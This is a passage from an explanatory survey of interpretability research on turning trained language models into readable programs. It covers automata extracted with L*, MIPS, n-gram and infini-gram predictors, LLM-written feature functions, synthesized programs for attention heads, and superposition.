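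However, the algorithm applies to the task, not to the trained network. A more direct check of the decompiler would be to run it on networks trained to follow known programs, like those in InterpBench, and count how many programs it misses. Until that error rate is known, a successful decompilation is much more informative than a failed one.

### Whole language models and their parts

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could become a simple RASP program, because its training data include so much grammar and world knowledge. They find it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, with the induction head as the best evidence so far. They leave the question to future work.

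Their method would need changes first. It assumes a learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2, but modern language models typically encode position differently. The 90 percent criterion would also need to change, since it compares only the most probable token and ignores the probabilities of the alternatives.

Follow-ups by Yang and Zetzsche and their colleagues extend the theory of which tasks transformers can learn, rather than the decompiler. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) comes closer to language with programs that imitate the attention patterns of individual heads. Its long-term aim is a complete symbolic description of a language model, but a program for an attention pattern describes only where a head reads from, not what it copies or what the MLPs do.

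## Automata extracted from trained networks

A D-RASP program follows the layout of its source transformer, head by head. An older line of research describes a network by the situations it distinguishes as it reads, regardless of its layout. The result is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state according to a table.

### A machine with three states

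This automaton rejects any text that contains "the the":

| State | If the next word is "the" | If it is any other word | Accepts if the text ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go to After-the | stay in Start | yes |
| After-the | go to Error | go to Start | yes |
| Error | stay in Error | stay in Error | no |

The machine accepts "the dog barks" because it moves to After-the, returns to Start at "dog" and stays there. It rejects "the the dog" because the second "the" sends it to Error, which it never leaves. The current state is the machine's entire memory. "Dog" and "the dog" both lead to Start, so the machine must treat any continuation of them the same way.

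A weighted automaton also has a number on each transition. It scores a text by multiplying the numbers along each path through the states that fits the text, then adding the products. With suitable numbers, the scores are probabilities.

A hidden Markov model is a weighted automaton of this kind. Each state has one set of probabilities for the next word and another for the next state. The state can't be observed directly from the text, so the model keeps a probability for every state, and these probabilities together are called its belief state. Suppose "food" has a probability of 0.6 in a state that stands for hunger and 0.1 in a state that stands for play. If "Jack was hungry" makes the hunger state 90 percent likely and the play state 10 percent likely, the probability of "food" is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. Such an automaton is already a language model, unlike the English Resource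 Grammar, because it gives a probability for each possible next word, though it may predict poorly.

### Dividing up the hidden states

Researchers first extracted automata from recurrent networks, which dominated language processing before transformers. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and computes a new vector, its hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the token. It works like a state machine, except that its states can vary continuously.

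In 1996, Omlin and Giles turned such networks into finite automata by dividing the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals. This sorted the hidden states into boxes, and each box became one state of the automaton. They fed the network every symbol from its initial hidden state, recorded which box the next hidden state fell into, and repeated this from each new box. Other researchers grouped the hidden states with clustering algorithms instead.

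Omlin and Giles's networks had eight hidden numbers, so dividing each number's range into two intervals makes 256 boxes. With fifty hidden numbers, the same division makes about 10¹⁵ boxes. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried the method on networks of that size and larger. The method had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states, although the languages these networks had learned need only ten.

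### Learning an automaton from queries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who later designed RASP, replaced the fixed boxes with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* needs answers to membership queries, about whether a given string belongs to the language, and equivalence queries, about whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the answer must include a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

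Suppose a network reads texts made up of only "the" and "dog", and has learned to reject any that contain "the the". L* fills in a table with a row for each beginning of a text and a column for each ending. Each entry records whether the network accepts the beginning followed by the ending.

1. The only ending at first is the empty one. The network accepts the empty text, "the" and "dog", so all three rows are the same. L* proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything.
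2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "the the", which the network rejects.
3. L* adds "the" as a second ending. The beginnings "the" and "dog" now have different rows, because the network rejects "the the" but accepts "dog the".
4. L* gives the beginning "the" its own state and tries each word after it. "The the" has another new row, so it gets a third state. All longer beginnings repeat a row that is already in the table.

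| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by "the" | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | Start |
| dog | accept | accept | Start |
| the | accept | reject | After-the |
| the dog | accept | accept | Start |
| the the | reject | reject | Error |
| the the dog | reject | reject | Error |
| the the the | reject | reject | Error |

This is the three-state machine from before. Two beginnings need different states exactly when adding the same ending to both can give different results. The smallest possible machine has one state for each class of beginnings that this rule creates. *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification* (2025) explains this principle as background to a related version of L*.

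Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. Equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues approximate them with a second, rough automaton built from groups of the network's hidden states, starting with all of them in one group. They explore this automaton and the proposed one in parallel and look for conflicts.

For example, the hidden states after "dog" and "the" may be in the same group even though L* has put the two beginnings in different states. The ending "the" separates those states, so the method runs the network on "dog the" and "the the". If the network's outputs differ, the group was too coarse, and a classifier splits it in two. If they are the same, L* was wrong about one of the strings, which becomes the next counterexample.

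The method therefore separates two states in the extracted automaton only when it has found real inputs that the network treats differently. But the two automata can agree with each other and both be wrong about the network. In one of 54 trials on randomly generated languages, this made the method stop at two states when the language needed five. In 36 of the trials, it recovered exactly the language the network was trained on.

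### Mistakes behind a perfect test score

The method was most revealing on networks that seemed to have learned their task perfectly. One network learned to recognise simple email addresses from 40,000 examples and got all 2,000 test examples right. Within seconds, the search for counterexamples found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such mistakes in 400 seconds.

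Another network was trained to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It also had a perfect test score. L* proposed the correct seven-state automaton within ten seconds, but the method rejected it 85 seconds later because the network wrongly accepted "aca11". After 400 seconds the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on more than 99.9 percent of sampled strings. It matched the network more closely than the seven-state automaton did, but described the task much less accurately.

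Extracting an automaton from the email network was harder still. L* proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

No finite automaton can recognize nested brackets exactly, because tracking unlimited depth would take an unlimited number of states. Applied to a network trained on nested brackets, L* produced automata for deeper and deeper nesting, and each counterexample raised the depth limit by one. At a depth of eight, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had made no errors on more than 44,000 training examples.

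### From a state machine to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called MIPS that turns states into formulas, which are closer than a table of states to the kind of program a person would write. MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task without errors, then simplifies the weights in ways that leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

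The hidden states of such a network often form tight clusters, which MIPS tries to convert to integers or bits. For integers, it uses what Michaud and colleagues call an integer autoencoder. If a hidden number only takes values near 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values can be rewritten as 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2. The network then amounts to a lookup table on these integers, and symbolic regression searches for the simplest formula that reproduces the table.

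For adding two binary numbers, lowest digit first, the hidden states formed four clusters, which represent two bits. With clearer names, the generated program is:

```
carry = 0
for c, d in zip(first, second):
    output = carry ^ c ^ d
    carry  = carry + c + d > 1
```

The sign `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program uses the method taught in school, which MIPS found without seeing any human code. Michaud and colleagues also verified by hand, with a proof-checking tool, that the program is correct for binary numbers of any length.

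The simplification step made the extracted programs much easier to read. On the task of summing the last five numbers, the program extracted without this step has lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. The simplified program stores the last five numbers in five variables and adds them. Both programs give the same answers.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, the comparison model in January 2024, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts and saw only one short pair of input and output lists, while the recurrent networks were trained on thousands of examples. Michaud and colleagues present the two methods as complementary and do not claim that MIPS is better at programming.

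The 30 tasks on which MIPS failed are the more important figure, because each of those networks had a working algorithm that MIPS did not recover. The researchers had already discarded every task that the networks could not learn perfectly. Sometimes noise put a few wrong integers into the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding the majority symbol, the network stored its running result as a continuous quantity instead of as separate states. MIPS also failed on checking for balanced brackets.

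### Transformers have no running state

Because a transformer does not pass a single hidden state from token to token, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer's answers and its final internal vector. They then used L* to extract an automaton from the recurrent network. The transformers were small versions of BERT, trained to accept or reject strings from simple languages. About half the strings in each dataset belonged to the language, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

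| Language | Transformer correct | Automaton agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No "000" | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets up to two deep | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Brackets up to four deep | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Even number of 0s and of 1s | 53.1% | 75.7% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 69.1% |

The method works well on languages that the transformer has learned. But for brackets nested up to four deep, the automaton matched the language exactly, so it did not reproduce the transformer's mistakes. When the transformer had not learned the language, the automaton captured only part of the transformer's behaviour.

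These less accurate automata were also large, with around 30 states. The correct ones have fewer than ten, and divisibility by 3 needs only three. Zhang, Wei and Sun take the extra states as a sign that the transformer had memorised long patterns instead of learning the rule. This explanation is plausible and fits Huang and colleagues' difficulty in decompiling networks that do not generalise. But some of the extra states may have come from the recurrent network trained to imitate the transformer, since it agreed with the transformer only 65 percent of the time on the divisibility task.

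In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) show that a recurrent calculation can reproduce a single attention layer exactly. They then propose approximating it with a weighted automaton, without training an imitation. Their procedure fills in a table of beginnings and endings much like the one in L*, but with the model's numerical output in each cell. The number of states the automaton needs equals the rank of the complete table, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a weighted sum of the others.

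With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and beginnings of up to three tokens, the table has about 10¹² rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues report that its size prevented them from trying the method on real transformers.

### Automata that imitate language models

L* learns from yes-or-no answers, so it has to be adapted for a language model, which gives probabilities. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, compare the probabilities the model gives after different beginnings of a string and treat small differences as noise. On recurrent language models, the resulting automata often predicted better than weighted automata extracted from the same kind of numerical table. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, extended this approach to GPT-2 with a rule that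 restricts its output by giving many tokens zero probability. This is a much smaller problem than describing everything GPT-2 can write.

The largest automata drawn from language models are hidden Markov models. To build one, researchers sample a lot of text from the language model and train the hidden Markov model to predict it. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) distilled hidden Markov models with 32,768 states from GPT-2 Large and from a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They trained the second on 5 million samples.

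The hidden Markov models were distilled to assist the original language models, not to replace them. Suppose a user wants a story to contain the phrase "gets cold". The language model gives a probability for each possible next token, the hidden Markov model estimates how likely that token is to lead to the phrase later, and the system multiplies the two numbers. A three-state automaton checks whether the phrase has appeared. The method met such requirements every time. Researchers still use distilled hidden Markov models in this supporting role, for instance to steer the training of reasoning models in *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026).

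Extracted automata do poorly as compressed descriptions of a network. According to *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), a hidden Markov model with h states and a vocabulary of V tokens has h² numbers for moving between states, hV for producing tokens and h for the starting state. The version in *Norm-Q* (2025), with 4,096 states and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has 223 million numbers. By the same formula, a model with 32,768 states has about 2.7 billion, while GPT-2 Large has only 774 million weights.

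They also lose much of the original model's knowledge. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, tested a hidden Markov model distilled from GPT-2 Large on a text that begins "they fired the coach after just one". A good predictor would predict "season" or "game" next. Replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changed the model's predictions.

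Yidou-Weng and colleagues used the transformer, instead of the hidden Markov model, to set the belief state from the text so far. This cut next-token perplexity by 60 percent, but perplexity over whole continuations fell by only 10 to 15 percent. So a good part of the loss comes from how the hidden Markov model processes the context, at least for the next few words.

Training hidden Markov models directly on human text has not produced strong language models either. *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models* (2020) also used 32,768 states. The best model in *Dynamic Programming in Rank Space* (2022) reached a perplexity of 126.4 on a standard collection of newspaper text, and models with more states tended to have lower perplexity.

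The evidence that transformers can represent belief states is better when the text was generated by a hidden Markov model. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) reports that language models can predict such text almost as well as theoretically possible after seeing enough of it in the prompt. According to *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), a linear calculation can recover the belief states from the models' internal vectors. The researchers knew what to look for because they chose the hidden states in these experiments, but nobody has a list of hidden states for English.

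### How many states a language needs

Limited memory is the main reason for the poor fit. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that a hidden Markov model can carry at most log₂(n) bits of information from the past to the future, where n is its number of states. With 32,768 states, the limit is 15 bits however well the model is trained, and doubling the number of states adds only one more.

Fifteen bits of memory are not enough for even a simple children's story, which requires keeping track of at least two things, such as who is hungry and what he is looking for. To remember two words chosen independently from the 1,500 basic words of TinyStories, an automaton needs 1,500², or 2.25 million, states.

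Nesting adds few states on its own if its depth is limited. In "The dog that the cats chase barks", the verbs agree with the subjects in reverse order, so a reader must remember whether each open subject is singular or plural. For up to three open subjects, this takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 states. But the automaton must track these facts together with everything else, and the state counts for independent facts multiply. Combining the 15 states with the two remembered words gives almost 34 million states.

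Copying requires far more states. An automaton that can repeat any five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 needs a separate state for each possible sequence, or 10²⁰ in total. The copying program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a transformer has six lines and works on far longer strings, provided no token repeats. Attention can look back at the words themselves, so it doesn't need a state set up in advance for every combination.

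A program can be readable even when the equivalent automaton has many states. If the inputs are digits, an automaton that computes the sum of the last five needs at least 10,000 states, because it must distinguish every possible sequence of the last four digits. The MIPS program computes the same sum with five variables, and it is easy to follow because the states have a regular structure that a formula can describe.

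The hidden Markov models distilled from language models have no such formula. Their states have numbers instead of names, and each is defined by tens of thousands of probabilities. Predicting the next word also requires summing over all 32,768 states, because the probability is usually spread over many of them. As with GPT-2, every step is explicit, but there are too many for a person to work through by hand.

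## Predicting text with word-sequence rules and written features

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. To predict the next token, an n-gram model finds every occurrence of the previous n − 1 tokens in a large collection of text, called the corpus, and counts which tokens came next. The model is an automaton whose states are easy to read, because each state is just those n − 1 tokens. The theorems in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) concern n-gram models because all their probabilities can be computed exactly and inspected easily. An n-gram model does not represent anything inside a neural network, so it can only match the network's outputs.

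### Counting and backing off

Suppose a corpus gives these invented counts for "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for":

| Context | Times in the corpus | Followed by "food" | Probability of "food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| for | 50,000 | 100 | 0.002 |
| looking for | 2,000 | 80 | 0.04 |
| went looking for | 400 | 40 | 0.10 |
| hungry, so he went looking for | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| was hungry, so he went looking for | 0 | 0 | none |

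Longer contexts predict the next token better but are rarer, and most long ones never occur in the corpus. An n-gram model therefore backs off, dropping the oldest token until it finds a context that the corpus contains. Here it drops "Jack" and then "was", and gives "food" a probability of 0.75.

The whole method fits in four lines:

```
def predict(context, corpus):
    while corpus.count(context) == 0:
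        context = context[1:]
    return corpus.shares_of_next_token(context)
```

The estimate of 0.75 comes from only four sentences. If the fourth sentence continues with "his", the model gives every token except "food" and "his" a probability of zero, so a story in which Jack looks for berries has an infinite cross-entropy. Older n-gram models therefore use smoothing, which moves some probability from sequences in the corpus to sequences that don't appear in it.

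### Short code, enormous table

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of program on up to 5 trillion tokens, with no limit on n. Traditional models store a table of counts that would take 28 terabytes for 5-grams alone on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Infini-gram instead keeps the corpus and a list of every position in it, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. The corpus and the list take 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for a corpus of that size.

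Liu and colleagues tested Infini-gram on human-written text, using a corpus of 360 billion tokens from which they had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. Infini-gram gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for an ordinary 5-gram model. Its accuracy was above 75 percent when it could match at least 15 tokens of context, but the median match was six tokens.

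The index for this test takes about 2.5 terabytes by the same storage formula. Llama 2's largest version has 70 billion weights, which take 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The four-line program and its index are therefore about 18 times as large as a model that predicts much better. The table is also readable only in a limited sense, because a person can trace any prediction to the documents behind it but can't know what the program will predict next without running the search.

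The corpus contains information that the network did not learn. Liu and colleagues lowered the perplexity of the largest Llama 2 from 4.59 to 4.21 by mixing in infini-gram's probabilities. But their early experiments suggested that the mixture could make generated text worse, because infini-gram sometimes predicts a completely irrelevant token and the text that follows goes off topic.

### How often rules agree with a transformer

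A rule's accuracy on human text does not measure how well it matches a language model, because the model makes mistakes of its own. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured the match directly. He trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories and compared its predictions with those of rules based on counts from the same stories.

Each rule uses up to seven tokens of context. It can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. For Jack's sentence, one rule would search the stories for this pattern:

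```
hungry * * * * looking for
```

The pattern also matches "hungry, so she went looking for", so the rule can combine evidence from many stories about hungry characters. If the rule dropped the four middle tokens instead, it would search for "hungry looking for", which rarely occurs. With seven tokens of context, there are 378 different rules.

For every token in 100 new stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The chosen rule and the transformer had the same most likely token 79 percent of the time. On Wikipedia, with a transformer of 1.4 billion weights, they matched 68 percent of the time.

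These percentages are easy to misread, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's answer. With hundreds of rules to choose from, one will often agree by luck. Nguyen is clear that the rules describe predictions without explaining them. To turn them into a program, someone would also have to write down how to choose the right rule in advance, which he leaves to future work. The fairest figure for a working predictor is therefore the one for simple back-off, which needs no such choice:

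| Rule, with up to seven tokens of context | TinyStories: same top token | TinyStories: distance | Wikipedia: same top token | Wikipedia: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-off | 56.7% | 0.47 | 43.9% | 0.60 |
| Best unbroken run of recent tokens | 65.6% | 0.38 | 52.8% | 0.48 |
| Best rule that keeps or drops tokens | 71.1% | 0.34 | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Best rule of any kind | 78.0% | 0.27 | 65.0% | 0.39 |

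The last row is slightly below the headline figures because those come from a different measure of closeness.

The distance here is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn the rule's prediction into the transformer's. Suppose a transformer gives "food" a probability of 0.4, and a rule that has found only one matching story gives it a probability of 1. Both have "food" as their top token, but the distance between them is 0.6. A program that wrote stories with this rule would always choose "food" here, while the transformer would choose it less than half the time. The distance between back-off's predictions and the transformer's is nearly 0.5 for TinyStories and more than 0.5 for Wikipedia.

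Nguyen's rules get steadily closer to the transformer's full distribution as they get richer, so the richer rules do capture something real about its predictions. Matching the top token would not be enough to show this. A set with one rule for each word in the vocabulary, each certain of its own word, would always contain a rule with the right top token, but those rules would usually stay far from the full distribution.

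A readable program may not need to match every prediction of a language model, since some reflect accidents of one training run. Nguyen trained five transformers on the same stories in different orders. A simple rule usually came close to their predictions where the five agreed with one another, even for rare contexts, but no fixed rule could match them all where they disagreed. Larger models were not clearly harder to match. After one training pass through TinyStories, the best rules agreed with the top token of a 160-million-weight model 77.9 percent of the time and with that of a 1.4-billion-weight model 78.2 percent of the time.

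### Easy tokens and hard ones

All these percentages count every token equally. Liu and colleagues found that infini-gram is good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases such as "born in", and names. It is poor at recalling facts, for instance at predicting the first token of a name.

The story in which Lily asks "her dad for a cat" shows the same division. Many stories contain "for a", so a rule can predict "a" without any information about Lily. "Dad" and "cat" are the tokens that show whether a model uses what the story says about her tastes and her mother's refusal. Nguyen's test stories average about 220 tokens, so even 78 percent agreement leaves almost 50 mismatches per story, easily enough to include the words the plot depends on.

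Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, provide indirect evidence that simple rules miss the more capable part of a model's behaviour. They examined 1,418 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. For each snapshot, they tried to predict the log probability the model gave a word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words, measured with word vectors.

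A weighted sum of the three quantities explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation at its best point, early in training. The fit then fell, most of all for the largest models, although the sum still explained more than half of the variation. These larger models were already beginning to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so the three quantities describe language models best before the models perform well. Explaining half of the variation is also a much weaker result than matching half of the predictions, and the test left out names, which are hard for n-gram rules.

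*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) moves further from familiar text by testing translation into invented languages described in the prompt. One language has no pronouns, puts the verb last and marks the past tense with "-qw". For most of the grammatical rules in the experiment, infini-gram searches of eight training corpora did not rank any part of the correct answer first. Nobody had written in these languages before, so this result is unsurprising, but it rules out replacing the model with a table of past text, however large.

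### Copying from the prompt

An n-gram model can also search the prompt, where the words of an invented language do appear. *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) added a hand-built version of an induction head, the component that finds an earlier match for the current text and copies what came next.

In an example from Kim and colleagues, a writer has submitted a paper to the "international conference on learning representations", mentions the "international conference on deep learning", and then writes "international conference on" again. In the corpus, this phrase occurs 30 times, followed by "information" 18 times, "learning" 10 times and "machine" twice. In the prompt, it has already occurred twice, followed once by "learning" and once by "deep". The prompt is much smaller than the corpus but more relevant, so the researchers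 generally prefer it unless the corpus has a longer match.

Exact matches are rare within one prompt, so the system, Induction-Gram, also looks for similar passages and gives more weight to closer matches. The table shows how often each method's top token was the actual next token in three collections of text. BabyLM is mostly language suitable for children, FineWeb is web pages, and the Pile is a broad mixture of text.

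| Predictor | BabyLM | FineWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram with 383 billion tokens | 33.5% | 39.3% | 49.2% |
| Exact copying from the prompt | 37.0% | 19.6% | 32.6% |
| Approximate copying from the prompt | 42.7% | 28.3% | 38.5% |
| Induction-Gram | 49.4% | 38.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama 2 with 7 billion weights | 62.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% |

On BabyLM, exact copying from a prompt of at most 1,024 tokens did better than a search through 383 billion tokens. The full system still trailed a fairly small language model from 2023 by 13 to 19 percentage points. On web pages, adding the copying step made infini-gram slightly worse.

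Kim and colleagues' system seems only partly interpretable when it makes predictions, though they call it completely interpretable. They trained a small transformer of three or four layers to imitate a larger language model, and the system uses it to identify similar passages. A reader can see which passage a prediction came from, but not why the transformer rated that passage as relevant.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) suggests a more readable substitute. It proves that a two-layer induction circuit can compare the current context with every earlier one, position by position, and weight each earlier context by an exponential function of the overlap. The matching tokens need not be consecutive. This serves much the same purpose as smoothing in older n-gram models, and a person could write the formula in a few lines. But the formula only matches identical tokens, so "hungry"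 would not match "starving".

### Rules and features that language models write

Language models can now write the rules. In the Stanford student project *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang trained a small code-writing model to produce a Python function from 100 input-output examples. They report perfect or near-perfect recovery on 9 of 11 tasks, with five of the recovered programs passing every new test case and the other four passing 87 to 96 percent. The targets were short programs they already had, such as the rules of rock paper scissors, rather than language models.

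The results depended heavily on good examples. In a second experiment, a different model had to choose its own test inputs, and its programs passed an average of 61 percent of cases, up from 28 percent before training. A person studying a real language model faces this harder problem, because nobody supplies the inputs that reveal the model's rule.

Tey and Jiang also tried to recover functions for two narrow behaviours of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was advising whether to buy a house, given its price, floor area and distance from a school. The recovered function returns "yes" only if the price is below 150,000, the floor area is above 1,000 square feet and the distance figure is above 0.2. It agreed with Gemini on 87 percent of new cases.

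The rule is clear, but the 87 percent is hard to judge without knowing how often Gemini answered "no". When the task is to pick a favourite of two numbers, the recovered program always returns the second and is right 72 percent of the time.

*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) describes LeaPR models, which make predictions using many small pieces of code. A language model writes these pieces as feature functions, each of which takes an input and returns a number. Decision trees then combine the numbers into a prediction through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. One version of the method finds the branch of the tree with the most errors, shows the language model some examples from it, and prompts it to write new features that would separate them. The finished predictor contains no neural network.

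LeaPR's one text task was to distinguish human writing from that of ChatGPT and Claude. Its best model had an F1 score of 98.8, compared with 99.0 for Ghostbuster, a specialised detector, and 98.1 for a fine-tuned transformer. Two of the LeaPR model's three most important features were the share of quotation marks that are curly and the share of characters inside brackets. Human writers in this collection tended to use only curly or only straight quotation marks, while the AI texts often mixed them. The readable features thus show that much of the task could be solved without understanding the text, so the high scores are weak evidence that such features can model language.

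Larger predictors are also harder to read. Each predictor can use up to 1,000 features and combines them through 500 trees, and one chess model needed as many as 50,000 lines of feature code.

In chess, LeaPR's best model estimated the winner's chances slightly more accurately than a transformer trained on 250 times as many positions. But LeaPR gained almost nothing from more data. Its best score for choosing the strongest move was 33.5 percent, while a transformer trained on ten times as much data as the first reached 58.5 percent. Poesia and Sampaio point out that LeaPR's features cannot build on one another the way a network's layers do.

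That restriction would be a serious problem for stories. A function could check whether the text mentions hunger, but predicting "food" also depends on who is hungry and whether they have eaten since, so the program would need features computed from other features. The predictor would also have to choose among 10,000 tokens instead of two labels. Nobody appears to have published a program of this kind, written by a person or an AI agent, that generates ordinary text.

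## Readable code for parts of trained language models

A program can replace one part of a trained language model while the network does the rest. This is a more modest goal than writing a program that produces whole stories, and it is easier to test because researchers can swap in the code and measure how much worse the model gets.

### Programs for attention patterns

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas had a language model write Python functions that imitate attention heads. Each function takes a sentence and returns a table with the attention weight from every token to every token it can read from. A very simple one might look like this:

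```
def first_token_head(sentence):
    tokens = tokenize(sentence)
    weights = zeros(len(tokens), len(tokens))
    weights[:, 0] = 1
    return tokens, weights
```

This function sends all the attention at every position to the first token.

Hayes and colleagues ran four models on TinyStories text and recorded the attention patterns of 1,664 heads. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest attention weights and asked it to write a function that matched the pattern. They then showed Claude where its function matched best and worst, and let it revise the function once. The library of programs cost about $150.

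They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern:

overlap = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the head's attention from position i to position j, and Âᵢⱼ is the program's. Suppose a head at "for" puts 0.7 of its attention on "hungry" and 0.3 on "Jack", while the program puts 0.5 on each. The program has then misplaced a fifth of the attention. The smaller values for each word add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67 percent.

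| Model | Heads | Mean overlap of the best program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion weights | 704 | 74% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 672 | 79% |

An appendix to the paper gives lower means of 61 percent for GPT-2 and 67 percent for TinyLlama. The programs fit BERT, the fourth model, much less well. BERT's heads can also read from later tokens, which allows more complicated patterns.

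Hayes and colleagues tried the programs in their library on every head and kept whichever scored highest. This was almost never the program that Claude had written for that head, which in TinyLlama had an average overlap of only 28 percent with the head. Much of the success therefore comes from having hundreds of candidates. But unlike Nguyen's n-gram rules, the chosen program stays the same for every token, so it is a working substitute for the head.

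To test the programs, the researchers replaced the real attention patterns with the programs' patterns, starting with the heads whose patterns the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16 percent. Accuracy on six multiple-choice tests hardly fell until they had replaced 30 to 40 percent of the heads.

These figures are less impressive when compared with the effect of deleting the same heads. In TinyLlama, deleting up to roughly the first quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them did. On the multiple-choice tests, the two methods did about equally well until roughly half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's had been deleted or replaced. This is probably because many of the heads that are easiest to replace attend mainly to the first token. A head must put its attention somewhere even when it has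 nothing useful to copy, much as Tracr's compiled heads default to their starting token. The five-line function above describes such a head well, but the head has little effect on the output.

Replacing heads with programs works better than deleting them for heads that matter more. In GPT-2 and the 3-billion-weight Llama, replacement gave lower perplexity than deletion at every level Hayes and colleagues tested. This is the best evidence that the code captures something the models use.

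The code also replaces only the attention pattern, so the head's original matrices still determine what it copies. In GPT-2, the query and key matrices hold one sixth of the weights in each layer, so perfect programs for all 144 patterns would still leave five sixths of those weights unexplained. The programs also start from the text, while a real head works from the residual stream, which earlier layers have already modified. To find grammatical relations, the programs can call spaCy, a software library whose English parser is itself a trained neural network, so a short program that relies on it is less readable than it looks.

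### Rules for what a head writes

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to describe what a head adds to the residual stream as well as where it reads. They used sparse autoencoders to split the output of each head in GPT-2 small into features, then looked for rules that predict when a feature is active. One of their illustrations is:

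```
[Canadian city] ... speaks → English
```

The rule makes "English" more likely if a Canadian city occurs anywhere before "speaks". Such a rule requires two positive scores, both computed from the attention head's weights. The attention score measures how strongly "speaks" makes the head attend to the city, and the value score measures how much the city then activates the output feature.

A word can also attract attention and have a negative value score. "Montreal" might be such a word, since most people there speak French. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, because the feature is active only if the word is absent. If a text contains both kinds of word, the outcome can depend on how often each occurs. People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, which rarely show what suppresses it. Friedman and colleagues found absence rules for more than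 a quarter of the features even in the first layer.

About 100 rules of the simple "city ... speaks" kind described a majority of the features well. But the test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from an equal number that did not activate it at all. The rules also fitted worse in higher layers, where the inputs are no longer individual words.

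### Superposition

One likely obstacle to readable code is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a model must represent hunger, dogs and onions with only two numbers. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two. To represent several features at once, it adds their arrows. A later layer measures a feature by taking the dot product of the total with that feature's arrow:

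| Features present | Hunger | Dogs | Onions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hunger and dogs | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

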